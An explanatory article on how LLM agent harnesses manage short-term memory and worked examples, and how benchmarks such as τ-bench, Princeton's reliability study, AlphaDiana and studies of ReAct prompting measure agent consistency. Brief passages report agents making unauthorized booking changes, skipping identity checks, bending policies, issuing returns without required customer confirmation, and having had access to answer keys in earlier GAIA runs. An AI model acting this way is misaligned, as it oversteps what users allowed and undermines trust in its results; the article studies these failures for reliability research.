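# Short-term memory and worked examples in LLM agents, and their effect on reliability

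## How a tool-using agent remembers, plans and follows examples

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a web search or a booking system, and using what they return. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model itself only turns text into more text. A program around it, called the harness, builds the text that the model receives (the prompt), runs the tools that the model calls, and keeps or discards their output.

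The designer of a harness has to decide where tool outputs go during a task, which in effect means designing the agent's short-term memory. The designer also has to decide whether to include demonstrations (worked examples of a task done properly) in the prompt. Both decisions affect how much users can rely on the agent.

### One pass of the loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, definitions of the available tools, facts about the environment such as the working folder, and the user's request. The model then either replies to the user, which ends the loop, or requests a tool call. The harness runs any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again.

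Take an invented example. A user asks an agent to move a Tuesday flight to Wednesday, for at most 100 dollars extra.

1. The model receives the instructions, the tool definitions and the request. It asks for the user's booking.
2. It receives all of that again, plus its own call and the booking record. It asks for a search of Wednesday flights.
3. It receives all of that again, plus the search call and a list of flights 6,000 tokens long. It asks for the baggage rules.
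4. The baggage rules join the prompt. The model asks whether the user's payment card is still valid.
5. The card check joins the prompt. The model asks for the fare rules.
6. The fare rules join the prompt, and they include a change fee of 30 dollars. The model asks the booking system to move the user to flight 482.
7. The confirmation joins the prompt, and the model writes its message to the user.

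Flight 482 costs 55 dollars more than the old ticket, or 85 with the fee. Flight 428 leaves at a better hour and costs 90 dollars more, which looked affordable until the agent found the fee. The agent therefore needs one flight number from a long list four steps after the search, and nothing at the time of the search showed which number it would need.

Models handle text in tokens, each usually a word or a piece of one. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so the list of flights would fill roughly 15 pages.

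### Nothing survives outside the prompt

The model keeps nothing from one step to the next except what the harness puts back into the prompt. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the API as stateless by default, so developers send the full conversation history with every request. OpenAI also calls each text generation request "independent and stateless". Both companies will store a conversation on their own servers if a developer prefers, but the model still has to process the history again for each request, and OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens as input again.

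Anthropic also points out that developers can write earlier assistant messages by hand, rather than using ones its model, Claude, produced. A harness can therefore change the record of what the agent did, and the model has no other record to compare it with.

Codex mostly leaves the earlier parts of its transcript (the running record of the task) unchanged. Bolin explains that each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so OpenAI's servers can reuse the computation for that part. This caching greatly reduces the computation needed as the transcript grows, but cached tokens still count toward the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can use in one call, including its output. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens the window to "working memory" and gives its size as one million tokens for most current Claude models and 200,000 for the rest.

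The flight task needs perhaps 10,000 tokens, but longer tasks can need far more. Isabella He (2026), in *Context engineering*, ran a research agent that read eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each. By the end, its prompt had reached 335,279 tokens, so a model with a 200,000-token window could not have finished the task. File contents made up 96.3 percent of the prompt and the agent's own reasoning 1.7 percent. The task consisted almost entirely of reading, so file contents will take up a smaller share of the prompt in other agents.

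A larger context window only partly solves this. Anthropic reports that all models lose accuracy and recall to some degree as the window fills, an effect engineers call context rot. Designers therefore have a reason to remove old tool outputs well before the window is full.

### One flight number, five short-term stores

The table covers step 6 of the flight example, when the model needs the number 482. We assume that each harness has already applied its method to the search output.

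| Short-term store | What the prompt holds in place of the search output | How the number gets into the booking call |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | All 6,000 tokens | The model copies it from the list |
| Masked transcript | The search call and a placeholder such as "old result removed" | The model copies it from its earlier reasoning, if it wrote the number there; otherwise it searches again |
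| Summary | "Several Wednesday flights available from 55 dollars extra" | The model has to search again, because this summary lacks the number |
| File | "Results saved in wednesday.txt" | The model makes one more call, to find the cheap flights in the file |
| Program variable | Nothing, or one line that a script printed | The script passes it straight to the booking tool |

The full transcript keeps all the information, but the model receives the list at five successive steps, a total of 30,000 tokens, when only one number is needed.

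Masking replaces old tool outputs with a placeholder and leaves the agent's reasoning and actions in place. In Anthropic's *Context editing*, masking starts by default once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens and leaves the three most recent tool uses intact. A task this short would never reach that threshold. With a lower threshold, the harness would still have the baggage rules, the card check and the fare rules in the prompt at step 6, but not the list of flights. The developer's copy of the history stays complete, so a person can still look up what the model no longer receives.

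In He's account, masking is lossless because the agent can always call the tool again. This is true of a document but less true of air fares, which may have changed in the meantime. Masking also changes text in the middle of the prompt, so the cached computation after that point can't be reused. In He's test, masking kept the prompt to 173,137 tokens. The log also shows two empty calls to the note-taking tool before the agent recorded its second note, though one run isn't enough to establish that masking was the cause.

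Compaction goes further by having a language model replace the older transcript with a summary. In He's run, a summary of 2,783 tokens replaced hundreds of thousands. It contained all three of the main facts that He looked for and none of three obscure ones, such as a single cell from an appendix table. He chose the six facts expecting that split, and counted a fact as kept if its keyword appeared anywhere in the summary, so the test illustrates the problem more than it measures it. A detail that seems minor when the summary is written may matter later. The flight number is one row among dozens at step 3, but the task depends on it by step 6. A summary can also lose the user's own instructions. Users cannot always check what was kept. Codex, for example, now compacts through an OpenAI service that returns part of the result in encrypted form.

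The harness or the agent can save a tool's output to a file and keep only the path in the prompt. Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, works this way with large databases, storing query results and inspecting parts of them with ordinary command-line tools. The stored copy is exact, but reading it takes an extra step, and the model has to look in the right place. Agents can also write notes to a file, which saves more space. Like summaries, though, notes may leave out something needed later, because the model has to guess what will matter.

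Storing a tool's output in a program variable keeps it out of the prompt. In Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the model writes a short Python script that calls the tools, and only what the script finally prints reaches the model. For the flight, the script could add the fee to each fare, discard everything above 100 dollars and pass the number 482 to the booking tool, so the model would not have to copy it. LangChain, a framework for building agents, similarly lets tools read stored data that the model never sees. However, the model cannot react to information it does not receive. If flight 482 leaves from a different airport and the script does not check for that, the user finds out only after the flight is booked.

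### What a demonstration can convey

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt and continue it, with no change to their trained weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. A prompt with one example is a one-shot prompt, and a prompt with several is a few-shot prompt. Here is an invented one-shot demonstration for the flight agent:

```
Task: move booking R31 from Friday to Saturday, at most 50 dollars extra
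get_booking(ref="R31")                   -> Friday 08:10, change fee 20
search_flights(date="2026-05-09")        -> 310: 25 more; 355: 60 more
change_booking(ref="R31", flight="310")  -> changed, 45 extra in total
Report: moved to flight 310 for 45 dollars extra. Done.
```

A worked example shows the model how to format a tool call, such as how to write a date. Modern harnesses already supply much of this information. Codex, for instance, sends the model a structured definition of every tool, with its name, purpose and parameters.

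The example also shows the order of steps. The agent looks up the booking before it changes anything, so it learns about the fee before it picks a flight. The definition of a booking tool would not normally include this order. An agent that followed the example would have ruled out flight 428 from the start.

The example shows the agent stopping after one successful change, but it doesn't cover the case where every flight breaks the limit. A model that imitates it therefore has no pattern for going back to the user. A second demonstration that ends with the agent asking the user a question would provide one.

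If an agent does better with a demonstration than without one, it could be because it formats its tool calls more accurately, makes them in a better order or judges better when to stop. Comparing the two results alone does not show which.

Anthropic strongly recommends using examples, and prefers a few varied, typical ones to a long list of edge cases, but it gives no figures to support either recommendation. A developer can put an example in the standing instructions at the top of the prompt or write it into the history as if the agent had already done the task. An example in the history can be compacted along with everything else there.

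### Planning one step at a time or all at once

The flight agent in the numbered steps plans one step at a time, choosing each call after it receives the previous call's output. In a similar programming example from Anthropic, an agent runs a set of tests, gets three failures, opens the two relevant files, edits one and runs the tests again. It could hardly have specified the edit before reading the files.

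Alternatively, the agent can write the whole plan first, as a list of steps or a script, and then carry it out. For example, it can write "Look up the booking, find the cheapest Wednesday flight, add the fee, book it if the total is within 100 dollars" before calling any tools. The steps stay the same whatever the tools return, which protects the task from distracting or misleading output but also means the agent carries on when an output should have made it stop.

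Anthropic's internal tests suggest that the benefit of scripting tool calls in advance depends on the task. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, scripts cut billed input tokens by roughly 38 percent and left accuracy unchanged. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, including some for an airline, scripts left scores unchanged and raised costs by about 8 percent. Agents there make only one or two calls at a time, one after another, so a script has few calls to combine. The flight request is much closer to the τ²-bench tasks.

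Many agents combine the two approaches. Codex gives the model a tool for writing a task plan and revising it as it works. The plan is text, and it guides later steps only while it remains in the prompt.

### Success, consistency and user control

Wang, Ma and colleagues write in *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (2025) that memory helps an agent behave "in a more consistent, reasonable, and effective manner". An agent can have one of these qualities without the others.

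Average success is the share of attempts in which an agent completes the task. Consistency is the degree to which it does the same thing when given the same task again, so an agent can be consistently wrong, for example by wrongly booking flight 428 every time. Suppose two agents each handle the same ten flight requests ten times. One succeeds in eight of its ten attempts at every request. The other always succeeds at eight of the requests and always fails at the two that involve a child's ticket. Both average 80 percent, but users of the second agent can learn to change children's tickets themselves, while users of the first can't predict which attempt will fail. A measure such as pass^k, the probability of succeeding in all of k attempts, distinguishes the two agents.

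User control is the degree to which an agent keeps to the user's instructions and can be corrected or stopped. Suppose the user had added "ask me before you pay". A test that checks only the final booking would pass an agent that books flight 482 for 85 dollars without asking, because the booking is correct. The same test would fail an agent that asks, gets no reply and doesn't book, even though that agent followed the user's instructions.

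Some controls do not depend on the model's memory. Anthropic's agent software lets developers cap the number of turns, withhold permission for particular tools, and add hooks, which are small programs that can block a tool call before it runs. Hooks run outside the context window, so a hook that rejects any change costing more than 100 dollars keeps working even if a summary has omitted the user's limit. Hooks enforce only the rules that developers have programmed, so the user's other wishes still depend on the prompt.

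## How consistently agents behave: τ-bench and the Princeton reliability study

Measuring an agent's consistency requires running the same tasks repeatedly. In 2024 the company Sierra released τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that introduced the pass^k metric to measure consistency. A group at Princeton University has since split reliability into twelve measures and applied them to 15 models.

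### Simulated customers and a database check

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates two businesses, an online shop with 1,000 orders and an airline with 2,000 reservations. Each has a database that the agent can reach only through tools. Some tools only look things up, while others change the database, for example by canceling an order. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

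A language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never receives. In one task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of the two, she wants whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is "in debt and sad today, but very brief." The agent learns all this only by talking to her, so it has to ask for what it needs.

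The agent's prompt contains the company's written policy. The tools enforce some of the rules, such as by returning an error if the agent enters a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent must apply other rules itself. For example, the airline's free baggage allowance varies with membership tier and cabin, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

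After the conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent told the customer any required facts. In Mei Davis's case, the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else and mention $54.04 and $41.64. This check works only if each task has a single right outcome, so the developers ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks with low success rates for ambiguity.

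The check is fast and objective, but it covers only part of what a customer cares about. Yao and colleagues note that an agent can pass even if it issues a return without the explicit customer confirmation that the policy requires. A τ-bench score therefore gives little information about how much control users have over the agent's actions.

### Calculating pass^k

Researchers who test code-writing models often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This metric suits a programmer who can test every attempt and keep one that works. But a customer usually gets one attempt, and an airline needs the agent to handle the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed.

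Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. If its true chance of success is p and the attempts are independent, any k of them will all succeed with probability p^k. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(c,k) of those choices contain only successes. The share of all-success choices is therefore, on average, equal to p^k:

```
pass^k = average over tasks of C(c,k) / C(n,k)
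```

If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs of a task, its estimated chance of succeeding on one attempt is 6/8, or 0.75. Its estimated chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts is C(6,4)/C(8,4) = 15/70, or 0.21. This equals 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5, the chance of drawing four successes when picking four of the eight runs one at a time. Raising 0.75 to the fourth power would give 0.32, but this shortcut overestimates consistency on average. The pass@4 for the same eight runs is 1, because any four of them include at least two successes.

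Pass^4 also distinguishes the two flight agents from the previous section, which both averaged 80 percent. The agent with unpredictable failures scores 70/210, or 0.33, while the one that failed only on children's tickets scores 0.80.

### GPT-4o in 2024

GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models that Yao and colleagues tested, succeeded in 61.2 percent of retail attempts and 35.2 percent of airline attempts. Its pass^8 on retail tasks, the chance of solving the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25 percent. That figure would have been about 2 percent if GPT-4o had the same 61 percent chance of success on every task, and 61 percent if it always solved some tasks and never solved the rest. GPT-4o evidently solved some tasks every time, but its success on many others varied from run to run.

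Yao and colleagues also examined 36 failed retail attempts. In 55 percent of them, the agent used a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. Another 25 percent involved a wrong decision. In one case, the agent had been warned in the policy that the exchange tool works only once per order, so it should first collect all the items. It exchanged one item immediately and then could not exchange the other. In the remaining 19 percent, the agent completed only part of a longer request, sometimes dropping something the customer had asked for at the start. Yao and colleagues take this as a hint that agents need better memory.

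Removing the written policy from the prompt cut GPT-4o's airline score from 33.2 to 10.8 percent but its retail score only from 61.2 to 56.8. The retail rules are close to common sense, so the model could often guess them. GPT-3.5's airline score fell only from 10.8 to 9.6 percent, which suggests it had made little use of the policy.

τ-bench puts only modest pressure on short-term memory. It limits agents to 30 actions per task, and most of the input cost comes from the policy and tool definitions rather than tool outputs. A harness can usually keep the full transcript, so the original results say little about what happens when it has to discard something.

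### Scores in 2026

Newer models have nearly solved the telecom part of τ²-bench, the benchmark's successor. In these tasks, the customer also has tools and must do some of the troubleshooting. By May 2026, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* ranking listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3 percent and GPT-5.4 at 98.9.

In October 2026 results on LLM Reference's *tau-bench* page, Aleph Alpha's model Kolibri-1 scored 94.7 percent on telecom tasks, 76.7 on airline and 69.9 on retail, but only 38.1 on the banking tasks that τ³-bench added. These are average success rates, so they do not show how often an agent would succeed several times in a row.

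Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026), in *SEATauBench*, tested GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2.5 three times per task on τ²-bench, using corrected retail and airline tasks. In English, the average success rate was 62 percent, but the agents passed only about 40 percent of tasks on all three attempts. Across the nine runs, the three models together solved 92 percent of the airline tasks, 96 percent of the retail tasks and all the telecom tasks at least once.

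### Faulty tasks and a leaked demonstration

Some of the original failures came from faulty tasks rather than from the agents. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks, 24 of the 50 have known problems, such as wrong answer keys, contradictory policies or ambiguous descriptions. An agent that acts correctly on such a task may be marked as failing every time. The remaining 26 tasks form the checked set that the Princeton group uses.

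Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard also used to include an agent with demonstrations in its prompt. In December 2025 the group removed that agent's results because the demonstration file contained tasks from the test. The agent's scores therefore can't show whether worked examples help with new requests.

### Fifteen models, five runs each

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 checked airline tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning.

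Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero where they could, but reasoning models do not offer this setting. Even at zero, results can vary because servers batch and round calculations differently between runs.

The twelve measures fall into four groups:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, involve similar actions and use similar resources.
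- Robustness covers how much accuracy survives rephrased requests, tool faults and changes in data formats.
- Predictability covers whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety covers how often an agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could conceal rare but severe harm.

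### Why constant failure counts as consistent

Outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the runs succeed. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². The overall score is the average across tasks.

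With five runs, a task can have only three different consistency scores:

| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency | Estimated pass^3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Five failures score as highly as five successes because both outcomes are equally repeatable. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to measure reliability separately from ability, but it is easy to misread on its own. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online table of the study's results, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7 percent of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while an agent with 62.2 percent accuracy scores 0.69.

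Readers should also check which version of the study a figure comes from. The formula in an earlier preprint gave zero to every task whose runs did not all succeed or all fail, so four successes in five runs scored 0 rather than 0.36. The final version corrects the formula, after four readers reported the mistake.

### Similar actions in a different order

Rabanser and colleagues compared the actions in repeated runs in two ways. One measure compares how often the agent uses each type of action in each run. The other counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's. All 15 agents on the tracker score higher on the mix of actions (0.77 to 0.90) than on their order (0.58 to 0.78). The two scores use different formulas, so the size of the gap has no exact meaning, but agents do seem to choose similar actions more reliably than they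 repeat an order.

How much this matters depends on the task. A flight agent can check the baggage rules before or after the payment card without affecting the customer. But if it changes the booking before checking the fee, the customer may pay too much. Rabanser and colleagues accept that varied paths can be useful and suggest leaving this measure out where flexibility matters more than an auditable process.

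A worked example showing the order of steps might reduce this variation, but the study didn't test that because it never varied the examples in the prompt.

### Rephrased requests and tool faults

The researchers tested robustness to wording by having GPT-4o rewrite each task five ways in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They divided accuracy on these versions by accuracy on the originals and capped the result at 1. To test robustness to tool faults, they had the harness make some calls time out or return errors, then divided accuracy with faults by accuracy without them, with the same cap.

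On the tracker, every agent retained less of its accuracy under rephrasing than under tool faults. Rephrasing scores range from 0.76 to 0.96, while ten of the 15 agents score at least 0.98 for faults. Rephrasing reduced accuracy more on GAIA than on the airline tasks. On GAIA, reading a question slightly differently can lead an agent to run a different web search, whereas the airline's tools leave fewer ways to go wrong.

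The comparison depends on how severe the faults were. The harness selected 20 percent of calls for a fault. In the published pseudocode, however, it retries each selected call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 percent chance of success. Only about one selected call in ten would fail all three retries, so the model would receive an error on roughly 2 percent of its calls. The finding is good evidence that wording matters, but weaker evidence that agents cope well with unreliable tools.

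### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Over the 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. According to the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, though both were more accurate overall.

The overall score hides differences between its parts. Newer models are better at estimating their average chance of success, but on GAIA they have not become better at telling which answers are wrong. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Many agents already score close to the maximum for handling faults and format changes, so those parts of the score have little room to rise. How the overall score compares with accuracy therefore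 depends partly on how the researchers built the scale.

Rabanser and colleagues also had GPT-4o review the airline conversations for some of the conduct that the database check misses, including unauthorized changes, skipped identity checks, wrong payments and bent policies. The newest models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation. This review comes closer to measuring user control, but it relies on a language model's judgment. The researchers plan to replace that judgment or check it against human reviewers.

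### One harness for each benchmark

The Princeton study varied the model but used a single harness for each benchmark. Airline agents called tools directly, while GAIA agents worked in a loop that alternated between reasoning and acting. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other harnesses "could yield qualitatively different reliability profiles." The results therefore cannot show what memory or demonstrations contribute to any of the scores.

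The Princeton group's experience suggests that harness details can matter a great deal. In earlier GAIA runs, agents had access to a folder containing the correct answers and could find other copies online. They also failed every task involving a certain type of spreadsheet because the harness lacked a software component. The group fixed these problems for the final version.

*AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, October 2026) does vary the harness. It combined three models with three open-source harnesses, OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and OpenCode, and compared each combination with the model answering alone. All three harnesses lowered Qwen3.5-27B's scores on all five question-answering benchmarks, while ZeroClaw raised Gemma-4-31B's scores on all five.

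Zhou and colleagues then changed one component at a time while keeping the model, tasks, scoring and decoding settings fixed. In one test, average accuracy rose but the agent solved fewer distinct problems, so averages alone are not enough. Kimi-K2.6 in the OpenCode harness made four attempts at each of 30 competition math problems. With its normal tools, it got 104 of 120 attempts right and solved every problem at least once. Without the tool descriptions and related instructions, it got 116 right, solving 29 problems on all four attempts and one on none.

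Removing the tools therefore lowered pass@4 from 1 to 0.97 but raised pass^4 to 0.97. With tools, pass^4 was at most 0.80, because 16 failures, at most three per problem, must involve at least six problems. A user who could check the answers might prefer the version with tools, but one who needed the same result every time would prefer the version without them.

Skills, which are written instructions that the agent can open when needed, improved average accuracy in only two of 16 comparisons. In one combination, the agent opened the math skill on every attempt at a set of science questions, and its accuracy still fell. Skills are related to demonstrations but describe a procedure in general terms and need not include a worked example.

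In the memory test, agents stored information between attempts rather than during a single task. On the math problems, memory improved Qwen's results with OpenCode and worsened them with OpenClaw and ZeroClaw, whether the memory came from the same problem, other problems or the previous year's competition. OpenCode put earlier solutions into the prompt, much like demonstrations the agent had written itself, while OpenClaw and ZeroClaw retrieved summaries. But the harnesses also differed in prompt length and how they ran the loop, so the format of the memory may not explain the result. Qwen did better without any harness than with any of the nine memory setups.

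### How large a difference has to be

Small differences between two harnesses may come from chance alone. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (August 2026), Chen, Qian and colleagues ran three models ten times each on 150 single-turn tool-calling tasks at temperature zero. Across the ten runs, one to four tasks per model changed outcome. The difference between two runs had a standard deviation of 0.28 to 1.1 percentage points, so chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about two points.

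Minor changes to the prompt, such as adding a generic instruction to use tools, hardly affected the average scores but changed which tasks the models passed. Chen and colleagues report that this variation was 11 to 58 times the variation between reruns. However, they compare the spread of individual task results with the spread of whole scores, which is naturally much smaller. Their appendix also gives the rerun spread for individual tasks. Compared with that, the prompt changes produced roughly four times as much variation for the smaller Llama model, less than twice as much for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and about the same for the larger Llama model.

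Chen and colleagues warn against applying their results to agents that work over many turns, where an early difference can affect everything that follows. The Princeton data allow a rough estimate of rerun variation for such agents. The median outcome consistency on the tracker is 0.70, which implies an average variance of about 0.09 per task and run, after a correction for having only five runs. If two equally good agents both had this consistency on the same tasks, rerun variation alone would separate their scores by no more than the amounts in the table in 95 percent of comparisons.

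| Task set | Tasks | One run each | Five runs each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| τ-bench airline, checked | 26 | 17 points | 7 points |
| τ-bench airline, original | 50 | 12 points | 5 points |
| τ-bench retail | 115 | 8 points | 4 points |
| GAIA | 165 | 7 points | 3 points |

A more consistent agent would need a smaller margin. The margin would have to be larger for conclusions about new tasks, because the table doesn't include the variation that comes from which tasks happened to be in the benchmark.

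The gain in the Kimi test passes this check. The difference was 12 correct attempts, while rerunning the version with tools would typically shift its total by four or fewer, given how its 16 failures could have been spread across problems. But it is one striking result among eight tool-removal comparisons, and the change affected both the prompt and the available tools. The same margins apply to τ-bench results for IRMA, which restates the request and the rules at every turn, and for Anthropic's "think" tool. On the original airline tasks, a five-point gain from a single run of each version could easily be chance.

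## ReAct: hand-written example runs, and a test of why they work

The GAIA agents in the Princeton study alternated between reasoning and acting, a format that researchers at Princeton and Google introduced in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wrote out complete runs of a task by hand, including the reasoning behind the actions and the environment's response to each action. They put one or more of these runs into the prompt, added a new task, and had the model continue in the same format.

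In 2024 a group at Arizona State University changed the hand-written example runs piece by piece to find out which parts the agents depended on. Success rates fell sharply when the runs came from a different type of task. The group took this as evidence that the agents were imitating rather than reasoning, but those runs also left out commands the agents needed.

### Thoughts change only the transcript

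An agent's context consists of the tool outputs it has received and the actions it has taken. Earlier agents chose from a limited set of actions, such as opening the fridge or going to the table. Yao and colleagues added the option to write any text, which they call a thought.

```
context at step t          c(t) = o(1), a(1), o(2), a(2), ..., a(t-1), o(t)
choices at step t          A ∪ L
context after a thought    c(t+1) = c(t), thought
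```

Here o is a tool output, a is an action, A is the set of possible actions and L is all possible text. A thought only adds text to the transcript. It doesn't change the environment or bring back information, but it can help the agent carry a plan or a conclusion forward. ReAct keeps the full transcript, so every thought stays available until the task ends.

The main experiments used PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. It received no extra training, so its only source for the format was the example runs in its prompt. Annotators produced these runs by doing the task and typing their thoughts alongside their actions. In the question-answering runs, a thought preceded every action. In longer tasks, thoughts were sparse and their timing was left to the model.

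### Cleaning a lettuce

ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household. Its six types of task are putting one object somewhere, putting two objects somewhere, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it somewhere. A home can have more than 50 locations, and some tasks take an expert more than 50 steps.

In one of the hand-written runs, the task is to put a clean lettuce on the dining table. The game first lists 29 places in the room, from cabinets to a toaster. The run then goes as follows:

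1. The agent writes two thoughts. The first is a plan: find a lettuce, take it, clean it in the sink and put it on the table. The second lists places where a lettuce is likely to be, starting with the fridge.
2. It goes to the fridge, which is closed, and opens it. There is a cup, an egg and two potatoes inside, but no lettuce.
3. It goes to the dining table and finds 16 objects, one of which is a lettuce. It writes a thought noting this and that the next step is to take it.
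4. It takes the lettuce and writes a thought that it should now go to the sink.
5. It goes to the sink, enters the command `clean lettuce 1 with sinkbasin 1`, and writes a thought that the lettuce now belongs on the table.
6. It goes back to the table and puts the lettuce down.

The run has eight actions and five thoughts, and the game responds to each thought with "OK." The prompt contains two runs like this, both for the same type of task as the new one, though the new task might involve a different object in a different kitchen.

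The lettuce run shows the model the order of the steps, what to do when the first place it searches is empty, and the exact wording of the commands. The wording matters because the prompt has no list of commands. Apart from the two runs and the new task, the prompt has only a short introduction telling the model to interact with a household.

### Results in 2022

Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with prompts that contained the same runs without the thoughts. They also compared it with systems that other researchers had trained for each task. The results, in percent, are now of historical interest:

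| Task | Runs in prompt | With thoughts | Actions only | Trained system |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ALFWorld, best prompt | 2 | 71 | 45 | 37 |
| WebShop | 1 | 40.0 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| HotpotQA | 6 | 27.4 | 25.7 | 67.5 |
| FEVER | 3 | 60.9 | 58.9 | 89.5 |

WebShop is a simulated online store with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must buy an item that meets a customer's requirements. HotpotQA contains questions that require information from more than one Wikipedia passage, and FEVER contains claims to check against Wikipedia.

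The most striking result was on ALFWorld's household tasks. A general language model given two examples did far better than a system trained on 100,000 expert runs for each task type. GPT-3, given the best of the prompts, reached a 78.4 percent success rate.

ReAct did less for question answering. On HotpotQA it scored slightly below the 28.7 percent reached by a prompt containing only questions and answers. Adding more example runs didn't help. The best scores, 35.1 percent on HotpotQA and 64.6 percent on FEVER, came from combining ReAct with a method that reasons from the model's own knowledge and takes a majority vote over many attempts.

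Yao and colleagues also examined a sample of wrong HotpotQA answers. Invented facts accounted for 56 percent of the failures when the model reasoned without tools, and for none of ReAct's. But 47 percent of ReAct's failures involved faulty reasoning, and the agent often got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Developers of later agents, such as Manus, have also had to deal with agents copying their own history.

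### The choice of runs moved success by 23 points

The 71 percent success rate on ALFWorld comes from the best of six prompts. The annotators wrote three runs for each task type, and the researchers made six prompts from them, one for each ordered pair of runs. The six prompts averaged 57 percent, and the worst reached 48 percent.

Chance could explain part of this spread but probably not all of it. If all six prompts were equally good, their scores on the 134 test games would rarely span more than about 17 points, but they spanned 23. All the example runs were correct and came from the same annotation process, so a developer could not easily have told in advance which pair would work best.

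Yao and colleagues describe ReAct as robust to the choice of prompt. It did beat the actions-only prompts in all six comparisons, but its success rate depended on which prompt was used. A developer who writes two demonstrations and never tries others won't know whether they are closer to the best pair or the worst.

### Correcting an agent by editing its thoughts

The ReAct paper includes a small experiment on user control, in which an ALFWorld agent failed a task after writing a thought that contained a false statement. When a person deleted the statement and added some hints to a later thought, the agent succeeded. The edits worked because the transcript is the model's only record of its progress.

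This takes much less typing than entering dozens of actions by hand, and the user can change the agent's plan as well as its goal. But the user has to find the thought that caused the problem, and the published example covers only one task. Yao and colleagues left a systematic study to future work. They also did not measure how often an agent would solve the same game on repeated attempts, so their success rates don't show how consistent the agent is.

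### Changing the examples one feature at a time

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) started from ReAct's published ALFWorld prompts and changed only the example runs. They tested two GPT-3.5 models on all 134 games and, to save money, tested GPT-4 and Claude Opus on 60 games, ten for each task type. They ran all the models at temperature zero in spring 2024.

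The main variations were:

- **Mismatched examples.** One or both runs came from a different task type, such as cooling an object when the new task was to clean one.
- **Synonyms.** The runs used different names for objects and places, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", while the game kept the original names.
- **Placebo thoughts.** Every thought in the runs became a generic instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step.

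The table gives the percentage of games that each model completed.

| Model | Games | Matching examples | One mismatched | Two mismatched | Synonyms | Placebo thoughts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 134 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 30 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 134 | 44.7 | 17.9 | 5.2 | 47.6 | 41 |
| GPT-4 | 60 | 23.3 | 16.6 | 0 | 13.3 | 36.6 |
| Claude Opus | 60 | 56.6 | 60 | 6.6 | 50 | 30 |

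With so few games, 95 percent of comparisons between two equally good prompts would show a chance difference of up to 12 points for the GPT-3.5 models, or up to 18 points for the other two. Many of the differences in the table are smaller than that, but the drop with two mismatched examples is larger. Claude Opus went from 34 completed games to four, and GPT-4 from 14 to none.

One matching example run was often enough. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude Opus did as well with one as with two, and GPT-4's drop could be due to chance. Only GPT-3.5-Instruct clearly did worse, losing 27 points. The researchers also tried a prompt with six runs, one for each task type. This prompt was too long for GPT-3.5-Instruct, but the other three models scored close to their results with two matching runs. In both tests the matching run came directly before the new task, the position that had worked best for GPT-3.5-Turbo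 with six runs.

This is fairly encouraging for developers, because an agent that handles several kinds of request may need only one demonstration of each, as long as the prompt has room for all the demonstrations.
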